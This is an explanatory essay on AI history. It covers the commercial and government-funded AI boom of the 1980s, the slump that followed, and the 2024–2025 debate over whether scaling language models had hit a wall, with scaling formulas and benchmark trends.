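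Other companies besides Symbolics were also in trouble. Texas Instruments' AI business, which it reported together with industrial automation, lost money in 1987, and a major customer of its contract manufacturing went bankrupt. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* presumed that the customer was Lisp Machines Inc. The four leading expert system software companies, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and the Carnegie Group, all lost money and cut jobs in 1987 and 1988. These simultaneous losses are why the break is dated to 1987, although Symbolics' product sales must have started falling no later than the first half of that year.

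Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo were the main threat to Lisp machines. In early 1988 a high-end Lisp machine still cost about $50,000, and both Symbolics and Texas Instruments were trying to offer products priced between that and an ordinary workstation running Lisp software.

The maker of a specialized computer is at a disadvantage in such a race because it sells so few machines. If designing a new processor costs $20 million, that adds $10,000 to the cost of each machine when the company sells 2,000, but only $200 when it sells 100,000. The company with the larger market can therefore afford new designs more often. If a Lisp machine starts out four times as fast as a workstation at running Lisp, and workstations double in speed every two years, its lead disappears in four years unless its maker keeps up. According to the Computer History Wiki, Lisp machines lost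 because mass-produced processors became so fast that special circuits could no longer make up the difference.

Some customers also found that they didn't need Lisp to run a finished system. XCON's engine was first written in Lisp, and by late 1980 it took about 15 minutes to process an average order on a VAX. DEC had the engine rewritten in BLISS, a language for conventional system software, and early timings suggested that the same job would take about 1.5 minutes on the same computer, without any special hardware.

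Military customers mattered too, because DARPA had paid for many expert system projects that used Symbolics machines. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that orders from defense firms had slowed, which helps explain the fall in sales in 1987. Graylin and colleagues connect part of the fall with the end of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down missiles from space, but this is a weaker explanation because that program lasted until 1993.

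Symbolics made its position worse. It designed its own chips, circuit boards, operating system and even email software, and its managers disagreed about what sort of company it was. Russell Noftsker, its chief executive, later said that it had never been an AI company, though in its 1985 annual report the company had promised leadership in computers for AI. Brian Sear, hired in late 1986 to cut costs, wanted to sell the software separately from the hardware, while Noftsker wanted to concentrate on expensive machines. The board forced both men out in January 1988. Selling software for other companies' workstations might have given Symbolics a future. But its competitors were in trouble too, so bad management can explain only the severity of its decline.

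The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that one purpose was to escape a ten-year lease on factory space it had signed when it was much bigger.

Cheaper workstations should have made expert systems easier to sell, so they don't explain why the software companies failed. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) lists several other causes. The founders were mostly academics with little management experience, and they couldn't decide whether to sell products or consulting. Their software often didn't work with customers' existing systems. The companies also sold general tools to customers who lacked the skill to use them and wanted finished solutions to particular problems.

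Symbolics' accounts fit the last of these explanations. Its income from services, mainly training and consulting, doubled while its product sales collapsed, which suggests that its remaining customers needed a lot of help.

### Why relational databases succeeded

Haigh compares expert systems with *relational databases*, which store information in tables and let people ask for what they want without saying how to find it. A shop owner could ask for every customer in Ohio with an unpaid bill, and the database would determine which tables to search.

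Expert systems and relational databases had similar beginnings, as Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both led to impressive prototypes in university and industrial laboratories. Pioneers of each won Turing Awards, and startups with close ties to universities sold both as software platforms. Relational databases became standard at large companies and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses, while the market for expert system software collapsed.

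Haigh's explanation is that most companies struggled to develop the skills that expert systems required. They had bought the software to automate expertise, but then had to hire AI specialists to maintain it. A shortage of these specialists had pushed up wages, so few companies could afford a staff like DEC's.

Database specialists were also expensive, so the amount of skill required is probably only part of the answer. The kind of work mattered too. A company already had its customer records, and a clerk could enter a new one in a minute. The rules for an expert system were in people's heads, and a knowledge engineer had to spend months getting them out. A new rule can also change what the existing rules do, whereas adding a customer to a table leaves the other records as they were. A database can therefore grow a thousandfold without becoming much harder to understand.

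### What passed into ordinary software

Defenders of expert systems reply that the methods outlasted the companies that sold them. The National Research Council found that rule-based ideas had gone into databases and optimization techniques, and that methods for reasoning with uncertainty had spread to manufacturing control and diagnosing faulty equipment. In the same review, the council credited Lisp with a critical influence on later languages, notably Java, which, like Lisp, reclaims unused memory automatically.

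Some of the vendors moved in the same direction. IntelliCorp switched from expert systems to object-oriented programming, a way of organizing ordinary software. A former investment banker in Software Memories' *AI memories* thought this suited its product better anyway. An undated trade article, KMWorld's *Getting answers to questions*, describes a growing market for expert systems in customer support and diagnostics, but the suppliers were private companies that didn't publish their revenues.

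This reply is convincing about the technique. In the late 1980s the phrase "expert systems" appeared in books as often as "artificial intelligence". Its use then fell even faster, but part of that fall may have been due to a change of name. People who had worked in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any more.

This argument is less convincing as a defense of the boom. Investors had paid for a large, separate industry selling expert systems and the machines to run them, and they earned nothing from rules inside a database or a help desk program. Moving the rules into ordinary software also didn't solve the maintenance problem. Rules worked best where the subject was narrow and somebody was willing to keep them up to date, as DEC had been.

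## The national AI programs of the 1980s and the slump that followed

Governments spent heavily on AI while companies were buying expert systems. Japan announced a ten-year computing project, and the United States, Britain and the European Community responded with their own programs. The American program, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 but did not produce the intelligent machines it had promised.

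### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners counted four earlier generations of computers, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and much denser chips. The fifth was meant to draw conclusions from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, did the work with engineers on loan from Japanese computer companies. Over ten years the project cost more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

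ICOT chose *logic programming*, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. Suppose a program stores a list of parents and their children, plus one rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ada's grandchildren, the computer finds her children, Ben and Cleo, then looks for the children of each. Those two searches don't depend on each other, so two processors can do them at the same time. ICOT wanted a machine with about 1,000 processors that could apply rules at least 100 million times a second.

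But the computer can't look for Ben's children until it has found Ben. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* processors divide the rest evenly, the greatest possible gain in speed is:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With 512 processors and only 10% of the work in sequence, the machine is less than ten times as fast as a single processor.

By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and by its own account had reached the lower end of its target range for speed. The machines ran demonstration programs that proved theorems and analyzed legal cases. None of the machines became a successful product, partly because ordinary workstations had improved so much, and a smaller follow-on project moved the software onto those workstations. The project had met some of its hardware goals but had come nowhere near building a computer that could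 hold a conversation.

### The American reaction

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford promoter of expert systems, published a book about the project in 1983 with the writer Pamela McCorduck. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". His campaign to present the project as an economic threat was hugely successful, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Feigenbaum also cofounded three companies in the field he wanted the government to fund.

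The comparison with televisions was weak, because Japanese companies had taken over markets for products that already worked and had buyers, whereas nobody knew how to build a Fifth Generation computer. But the comparison persuaded politicians. Britain launched the Alvey program, Europe launched ESPRIT, and American companies pooled some of their research in a consortium called the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

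MCC's best-known AI project was Cyc. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, wanted to give a computer enough common sense to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 years of human effort. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* dates the project's start to 1984 and reports that Cyc had 1.5 million terms by 2017. Cyc never became the general reasoner Lenat had imagined. Haigh suggests that this was partly because so much knowledge was impossible to keep consistent.

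Haigh also writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These figures are hard to believe for Cyc alone and probably describe MCC as a whole. Over the ten years before Cyc left the consortium in 1994, 400 people would have put in 4,000 years of work, twice Lenat's estimate for the whole encyclopedia. The budget would have been more than $50 million a year, about a fifth of what the federal government spent on all AI research in 1987.

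### The assumption behind Strategic Computing

Roland and Shiman (2002) recount the American program in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the program as a pyramid. Chip-making services were at the bottom, followed by microelectronics, new kinds of computers and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. Progress at each level was supposed to support progress at the level above. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, sold the idea by linking it to the Reagan administration's military buildup and Congress's fear of Japan.

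DARPA's official plan, *Strategic computing*, proposed to exploit "recent advances" in AI, computer science and microelectronics. According to Haigh, it rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. That assumption is reasonable for programs that give right answers too slowly, but faster hardware doesn't correct wrong answers.

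DARPA chose three applications to advance the research: an assistant for fighter pilots, a battle management system for the Navy and a self-driving vehicle for the Army. The National Research Council reports that about 60% of the money went to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defense companies.

The schedule undermined the plan from the start, because the applications were supposed to use the results of the research but began before it. Martin Marietta, which was building the vehicle, had to demonstrate it in May 1985. Most of the university and company groups that were to supply its vision software received their contracts between January and August of that year, and three waited until 1986. Martin Marietta therefore bought most of its components off the shelf.

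### The autonomous land vehicle

The vehicle was a windowless box on eight wheels, about nine feet wide and ten feet high, with a camera in front. It drove in three steps:

1. The vision software found the edges of the road in the camera's picture and calculated a line of points down the middle.
2. The reasoning software compared these points with earlier ones, rejected them if they looked unreliable, and plotted a path.
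3. The control software compared the vehicle's position with the path and corrected the steering and speed.

Martin Marietta later added a laser scanner that measured the distance to objects ahead. The table combines Roland and Shiman's account with the figures in the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

| Date | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
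| May 1985 | Follow 1 km of road, at least 75% of it by sight | 1,016 m at about 3.5 km/h, 86% by sight |
| November 1985 | Up to 10 km/h on straight road, 3 km/h on a sharp curve | Passed |
| 1986 | Start avoiding obstacles on the road | 10 km/h over 4 km; work on obstacle avoidance began after the June demonstration |
| August 1987 | Up to 5 km/h off the road | 3.5 to 5 km/h on the first off-road drives and later trials, with about 75% of runs completed |
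| November 1987 | Average of 10 km/h on the road, top speed of 20 km/h | Average of 14 km/h, top speed of 20 km/h |

The original plan called for the vehicle's road speed to rise from 10 km/h in 1985 to 80 km/h by 1990. At a constant percentage rate of growth, it would have reached about 23 km/h in 1987, so the vehicle was close to schedule when DARPA abandoned it.

Its main trouble was that it could see only under favorable conditions. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the asphalt confused the vision software, which could behave differently from one day to the next. The University of Maryland supplied four programs for finding the road:

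- "Vanishing point" worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes concluded that the road had folded back under itself.
- "Flat-earth" was fast but worked only on level ground.
- "Hill-and-dale" coped with slopes but not with curves.
- "Zero-bank" solved the problem with curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

A faster computer would have fixed only the last of these problems. For the off-road tests, the engineers also chose routes without obstacles too small for the sensors to detect, so those results are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ground.

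DARPA's assumption about hardware was partly right. The National Research Council notes that the computing power of robotic vehicles grew from about half a million instructions per second on an early Stanford robot to about 100 million by 1989. Road speeds rose roughly ten-thousandfold between 1980 and 1989, from meters per hour to tens of kilometers per hour. More computing power made the vehicles faster, but they remained unreliable in changing conditions.

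Public demonstrations made matters worse. Martin Marietta could not risk an embarrassing failure in front of Congress and the press, so it avoided the experimental software it was supposed to be testing. On November 6, 1987, the day after the vehicle exceeded its speed goal, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven".

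DARPA then dropped the yearly goals and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them wanted to use it. The test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, and the Army had little interest in a robot that one officer dismissed as huge, slow and painted white. DARPA formally canceled the program in April 1988.

Other groups soon reached the speeds DARPA had wanted. At the Bundeswehr University in Munich, researchers drove a vehicle at 100 km/h on the autobahn using simple software that tracked the road's edges but couldn't detect obstacles. Carnegie Mellon continued with its own vehicles and a neural network called ALVINN, which learned to steer from a person's driving. By 1991 ALVINN was driving at more than 80 km/h, only a year after DARPA's original target date. According to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks.

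### How AI lost its place at DARPA

Most of the program's founders, including Cooper and Kahn, had left DARPA by the end of 1985. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who believed in the program, succeeded Kahn. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, replaced Amarel. Schwartz wanted DARPA to back whichever technologies were about to advance quickly, and he did not think AI was one of them. McCorduck later wrote that Schwartz cut AI funding "deeply and brutally".

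The cuts don't show up clearly in the available budget figures, which come from the National Research Council and include Strategic Computing.

| Year | All federal AI research | DARPA, basic | DARPA, applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $105.6 million | $21.6 million | $56 million |
| 1985 | $157.1 million | $34.1 million | $78 million |
| 1986 | $252 million | $41 million | $138 million |
| 1987 | $257 million | $44 million | $135.5 million |
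| 1988 | $274 million | $36 million | $151 million |

DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell 18% in 1988, but its funding for applied research rose by a larger amount, so the total increased. Schwartz had only just arrived, and any larger cuts must have come after this series ends. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37%, or about 45% after inflation.

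Besides disappointment with AI, Haigh mentions the general budget cuts of the Reagan years as a cause. A budget crisis in 1986 had already led to the cancellation of four of the five vehicles that Carnegie Mellon proposed to build. Strategic Computing officially lasted until 1993, but DARPA shifted its attention from AI to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction.

Some of the AI work succeeded. Speech recognition met its targets, and the Pacific Fleet put its battle management system to real use. The military also used a program called DART to plan troop and supply movements in the Gulf War of 1990–1991. A former director reportedly said that DART had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. That claim comes from a report by the AAAI, the AI researchers' own society, so it warrants caution.

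### How deep and how long the slump was

The other measures of the slump cover more years than the budget figures, and they disagree about when it ended.

| Measure | Peak or last success | Low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | Around 1999 | Early 2010s |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | 1980s | Below a third of the peak in 2010, and still falling | After 2010 |
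| Turing Awards for AI | 1994 | None from 1995 to 2010 | 2011 |

None of these fits the usual end date of 1993. However, the fall in attendance was probably larger than the decline in research, because the meetings of the mid-1980s had become partly trade shows. When the companies selling expert systems failed, their sales staff and customers stopped coming, whether or not researchers did.

Universities were less affected. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that he has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many established professors changed fields. Grants became harder to get, which mainly hurt graduate students and early-career researchers. AI also became a standard part of a computing degree. The 1991 model curriculum listed AI and robotics among ten areas that every computer science student should study, whereas in 1968 AI had been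 an optional advanced course.

AI's reputation therefore suffered longer than its teaching did. The decline in funding is the hardest of the three to put dates on. The American figures indicate that some research budgets fell from the late 1980s to at least 1996, but they don't show when the decline ended. The slump was also not worldwide, as the growth in South Korea shows.

### The work that went on under other names

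Some researchers avoided the term "AI" to protect their funding. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes a University of Washington history of computing that lists "informatics" and "machine learning" among the names they used instead. Companies changed their terms too, calling almost any program that applied rules to a complicated process an "expert system" in the 1980s and "business logic" in the 1990s.

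Other work had never used the AI label. Many people had described their field as pattern recognition or machine learning since the 1950s, and a lot of them worked in engineering schools. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group did not consider its work AI either. Its method combined two probabilities:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first term on the right measures how well the words match the sound, and the second measures how often people use those words together. Suppose somebody says "two cups of flour". "Flour" and "flower" sound the same, so the first term can't distinguish them. But if "flour" follows "cups of" 200 times as often as "flower" in the training text, the program calculates that "flour" is 200 times as likely, without anyone having to write a rule about baking.

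The method needed an enormous amount of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM got much of it from about 100 million words of legal documents that it had made machine-readable while defending itself in antitrust cases. In the late 1980s, IBM applied the same approach to machine translation. By about 1992, statistical methods were mainstream in language research and were displacing handwritten rules.

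AI also went into products whose buyers had no reason to think about it. Microsoft's Lumiere project, begun in 1993, developed software that estimated from users' actions whether they needed help and would mind being interrupted. This work became the basis of the assistant in Office 97. The National Research Council counted about 100 AI-related American patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the rules for patenting algorithms explain some of the increase.

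This is good evidence that technical progress continued through the winter. But not all of that progress was AI under another name. The statistical speech researchers had rejected the symbolic methods that most AI researchers believed in, and their success did little for the people whose grants had ended.

### Grading McDermott's worst case

In 1984 Drew McDermott set his worst case five years ahead, so 1989 is the fairest year in which to judge it.

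| What McDermott described | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail to roll | The vehicle rolled and met its main speed goals. DARPA canceled it anyway and turned away from AI, but the program lasted until 1993. | Half right |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project missed its most ambitious goals but ran to its planned end. The ministry started another ten-year computing program in 1992. | Mostly wrong |
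| Every startup fails | The leading expert system companies lost money and cut jobs. Others survived, including Gensym, founded in 1986, which built a substantial business. | Half right |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other large companies lose interest | The market for Lisp machines collapsed, but DEC still had 59 people maintaining expert systems in 1989, and IBM, Hitachi and others went on patenting AI methods. | Mostly wrong |
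| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Federal spending was still rising in 1988. Some budgets fell substantially in the 1990s. | Wrong by 1989 |
| Everybody renames their projects | Many researchers and companies did. | Mostly right |

Haigh therefore overstates the forecast's accuracy in saying that the disaster was happening "just as described" by the end of the decade. McDermott had himself doubted this version. A collapse did come, but it was slower and less complete than the one he described. Chandrasekaran's milder "AI dusk" better describes what happened in the universities, while the companies that sold Lisp machines and expert system tools went through something closer to McDermott's winter.

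## The slowdown warnings of 2024 and 2025

After neural networks returned to favor in 2012, researchers trained larger networks on more examples to see whether the errors kept falling. For language models they did, at a rate described by a simple formula. Under that formula, each improvement requires a larger increase in network size and training examples than the last. In late 2024, journalists and several well-known researchers began to warn that the leading AI companies had reached the point where even small improvements required large increases in both.

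### The scaling formula of 2022

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If a model assigned probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers report the average loss over a large body of text.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls predictably as models grow. They advised anyone with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised this advice after training more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind. They summarized their results in a formula:

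L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little text. Their sum is the *reducible loss*. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model must be trained on less text.

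DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The table shows what the formula gives for each model, using constants that other researchers later corrected.

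| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, published the correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors of the dots in a published chart, and found that the formula's constants didn't fit them. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla was trained with 20. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had caused the error by stopping too early. The corrected constants give a best ratio of about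 20.

### What ten times the compute buys

If a company always chooses the best balance of size and text, both penalties shrink at the same rate as training compute (C) grows:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a + b))

The original exponents, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, give a combined exponent of about −0.155. Increasing compute tenfold therefore leaves about 70% of the reducible loss (10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70).

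| Training compute | Reducible loss remaining | Improvement from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | |
| 10 | 70% | 30 points |
| 100 | 49% | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 34% | 15 points |
| 10,000 | 24% | 10 points |

The formula implies diminishing returns. The last step in the table takes a thousand times as much compute as the first and reduces the loss by a third as much. With the corrected exponents, ten times the compute leaves about 66% of the reducible loss instead of 70%, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 88. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to a different collection of text and got exponents that leave about 67%. With these revised exponents, progress takes somewhat less compute, but returns still diminish.

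Steady progress was still possible because companies increased their inputs exponentially. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. As long as companies keep funding that growth, the original exponents imply that reducible loss will shrink by about a fifth every year.

The formula is less reliable as a forecast for today's much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original experiments well, but predicts less accurately the further researchers extrapolate from small training runs to large ones.

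### Why lower loss is a poor guide to usefulness

Training Chinchilla with ten times the compute would lower its total loss from about 1.97 to 1.92, or by less than 3%. Even a drop this small can be important, because loss is an average over every token, and a few tokens can matter far more than the rest.

Suppose a solution to a physics problem is 1,000 tokens long and is correct only if one token, a number, is right. One model gives the right number a probability of 1%, and a better model gives it 50%. The loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.69. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the loss falls by only 0.004, about 0.2% of a typical loss, yet the better model gets the number right half the time instead of once in a hundred attempts.

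Conversely, a model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting legal boilerplate or the wording of recipes without solving any more problems. Researchers therefore can't tell from the formula whether useful ability will slow down, and have to test the models on tasks.

### The limit on text

The formula also shows why people worried about data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of text to model size and shows that it stays nearly constant when the two exponents are close. With 100 times the compute, the best model is then ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so a model with 10,000 times the compute would need 140 trillion.

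Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, although the true figure could be three times higher or lower. They expected companies to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Commercial practice makes the shortage of training text worse. Training on twenty tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company also has to pay to run the model afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for because small models are cheaper to run.

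Developers can also reuse text, which postpones the limit but does not remove it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that further repetition eventually stopped helping.

### The warnings in order

On November 9, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Some employees doubted that it was reliably better at programming. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also disappointed with new models.

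In the same week, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that the gains from scaling up *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had leveled off. Sutskever had been on the team that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and later cofounded OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

Sutskever went further at the NeurIPS conference in December. He compared data to a fossil fuel, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and said that pre-training as people knew it would end. He did not say that progress would end, and his suggestions for what might come next included AI agents, text written by models, and more computing time for each answer.

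OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and charged 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, the model most of its customers used.

GPT-5 followed on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* describes its benchmark gains as marginal and reports that many users found it worse to talk to than its predecessor. Altman blamed part of the bad first impression on a fault in the software that chose which version of the model answered. The launch revived talk of an AI winter, but Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence that November.

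Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told The Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". He also called this unlikely, but headlines about a wall tended to feature the first remark.

### The case for a slowdown

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been making the argument since 2022, when he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He pointed out that scaling laws are observations, which may stop holding, and that they don't measure whether a model understands anything. His main objection is that language models are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. Training on more text covers more cases, but in his view it doesn't make a model reliable on unfamiliar ones. Bar-Hillel had raised a similar problem for machine translation in 1960.

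Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that text is the wrong material for training AI. He calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of about 10^14 bytes. That is as much data as the training text of the largest language models, yet the child understands how objects move and fall, which the models have to infer from descriptions. LeCun wants to build "world models" that learn from video and other physical data. His comparison treats all bytes as equally informative, although much of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next.

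The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the most specific case for a slowdown in a series of essays in 2025. He accepted that *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and learns from success and failure, had replaced pre-training as the main source of progress, but argued that it was a very expensive replacement.

In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that using 10,000 times the compute for reinforcement learning produced the same gain as letting the model reason longer, with 100 times the compute.

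He also thought the early gains had been deceptively cheap. Suppose pre-training costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $1 million. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%, from $101 million to $110 million. Once reinforcement learning also costs $100 million, the next tenfold increase takes the total from $200 million to $1.1 billion.

Longer reasoning has a different drawback. A company pays for training once, but it pays for extra reasoning every time somebody asks a question.

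Ord's argument is harder to dismiss than the others because it doesn't depend on claims about what language models can never do. Its weakness is the assumption that methods will stay as they were in 2024 and 2025. Karpathy's reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 network showed that improved methods can achieve much more with the same data.

### How reasoning models work

OpenAI had released the first *reasoning models*, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, about two months before the press reports on Orion. These models write out their working before they answer. Their training adds a stage after pre-training:

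1. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics question or a programming task.
2. A program checks the results.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in successful attempts more likely and the reasoning in failed attempts less likely.
4. The process repeats with new problems.

The model gradually learns useful habits, such as checking a calculation or abandoning an approach that isn't working. The training requires problems and a way to check answers, but nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. This gets around part of the shortage of text. The model can also make use of extra computing time when it answers, because a longer chain of reasoning leaves more room to find and correct mistakes.

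OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, while o1 solved 74%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines the results of nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, into one score per model. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models score close to zero and later ones get nearly everything right. The index gets around this by estimating an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, d, for each benchmark at the same time:

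expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

Here, s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points. It has called the method an early attempt at combining benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the work and took part in it.

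Some companies released models both with and without reasoning, so comparing their scores on the index shows what reasoning added. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026.

| Without reasoning | Score | With reasoning | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
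| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built R1 from the same pre-trained network as V3, so pre-training can't explain the difference between them. The best models without reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year, so DeepSeek gained roughly a year's progress in under a month. Gemini's small gain shows that adding reasoning did not guarantee a large improvement.

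### Testing the warnings against the index

AI models kept improving during this period. Epoch AI first estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. It later analyzed models by type and found that, since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among models without reasoning.

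If the change came in April 2024, it preceded the first reasoning models by five months. Epoch AI says only that the two roughly coincide. A line with a single bend may describe what happened poorly, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought both a sudden jump and a faster trend.

GPT-5 looks less disappointing on this measure. It scored only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but it was almost exactly on the trend line for August 2025 and about 24 points above the original GPT-4. Users who compared it with the model just before it saw a small step because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement since GPT-4 in earlier models.

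A rough extension of the trend line for models without reasoning suggests that the best model might have scored about 144 by June 2026 if nothing had replaced pre-training as the main source of gains. The actual record, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was 162.5.

No model had beaten that record when Epoch AI collected its data on September 1, 2026, by which time the trend line had reached about 165. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that week, and Epoch AI's page on the model lists a score of 167. Before that release, the three months without a new record could have been taken for a plateau.

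Some of the hardest tests also became nearly useless within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), although Epoch AI has since corrected and shortened the set.

On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games without instructions, the best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which allows a fair comparison with other models. OpenAI also claims a score of 99.9%, but *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that this came from a setup using OpenAI's own tools for managing long sessions, so comparing it with the earlier 0.5% exaggerates the improvement.

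The best objection to this evidence is that it comes mostly from subjects where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI's April 2026 study found an acceleration in three of four measures, and those three lean heavily on mathematics and programming. It found none in the fourth, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2 that allows five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools. Companies have not trained their models for this setting. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, too little to detect a change reliably.

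Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. This gap doesn't show that the predicted stall happened, since a model can be worse at real work than its scores suggest and still be improving.

### What the warnings got right

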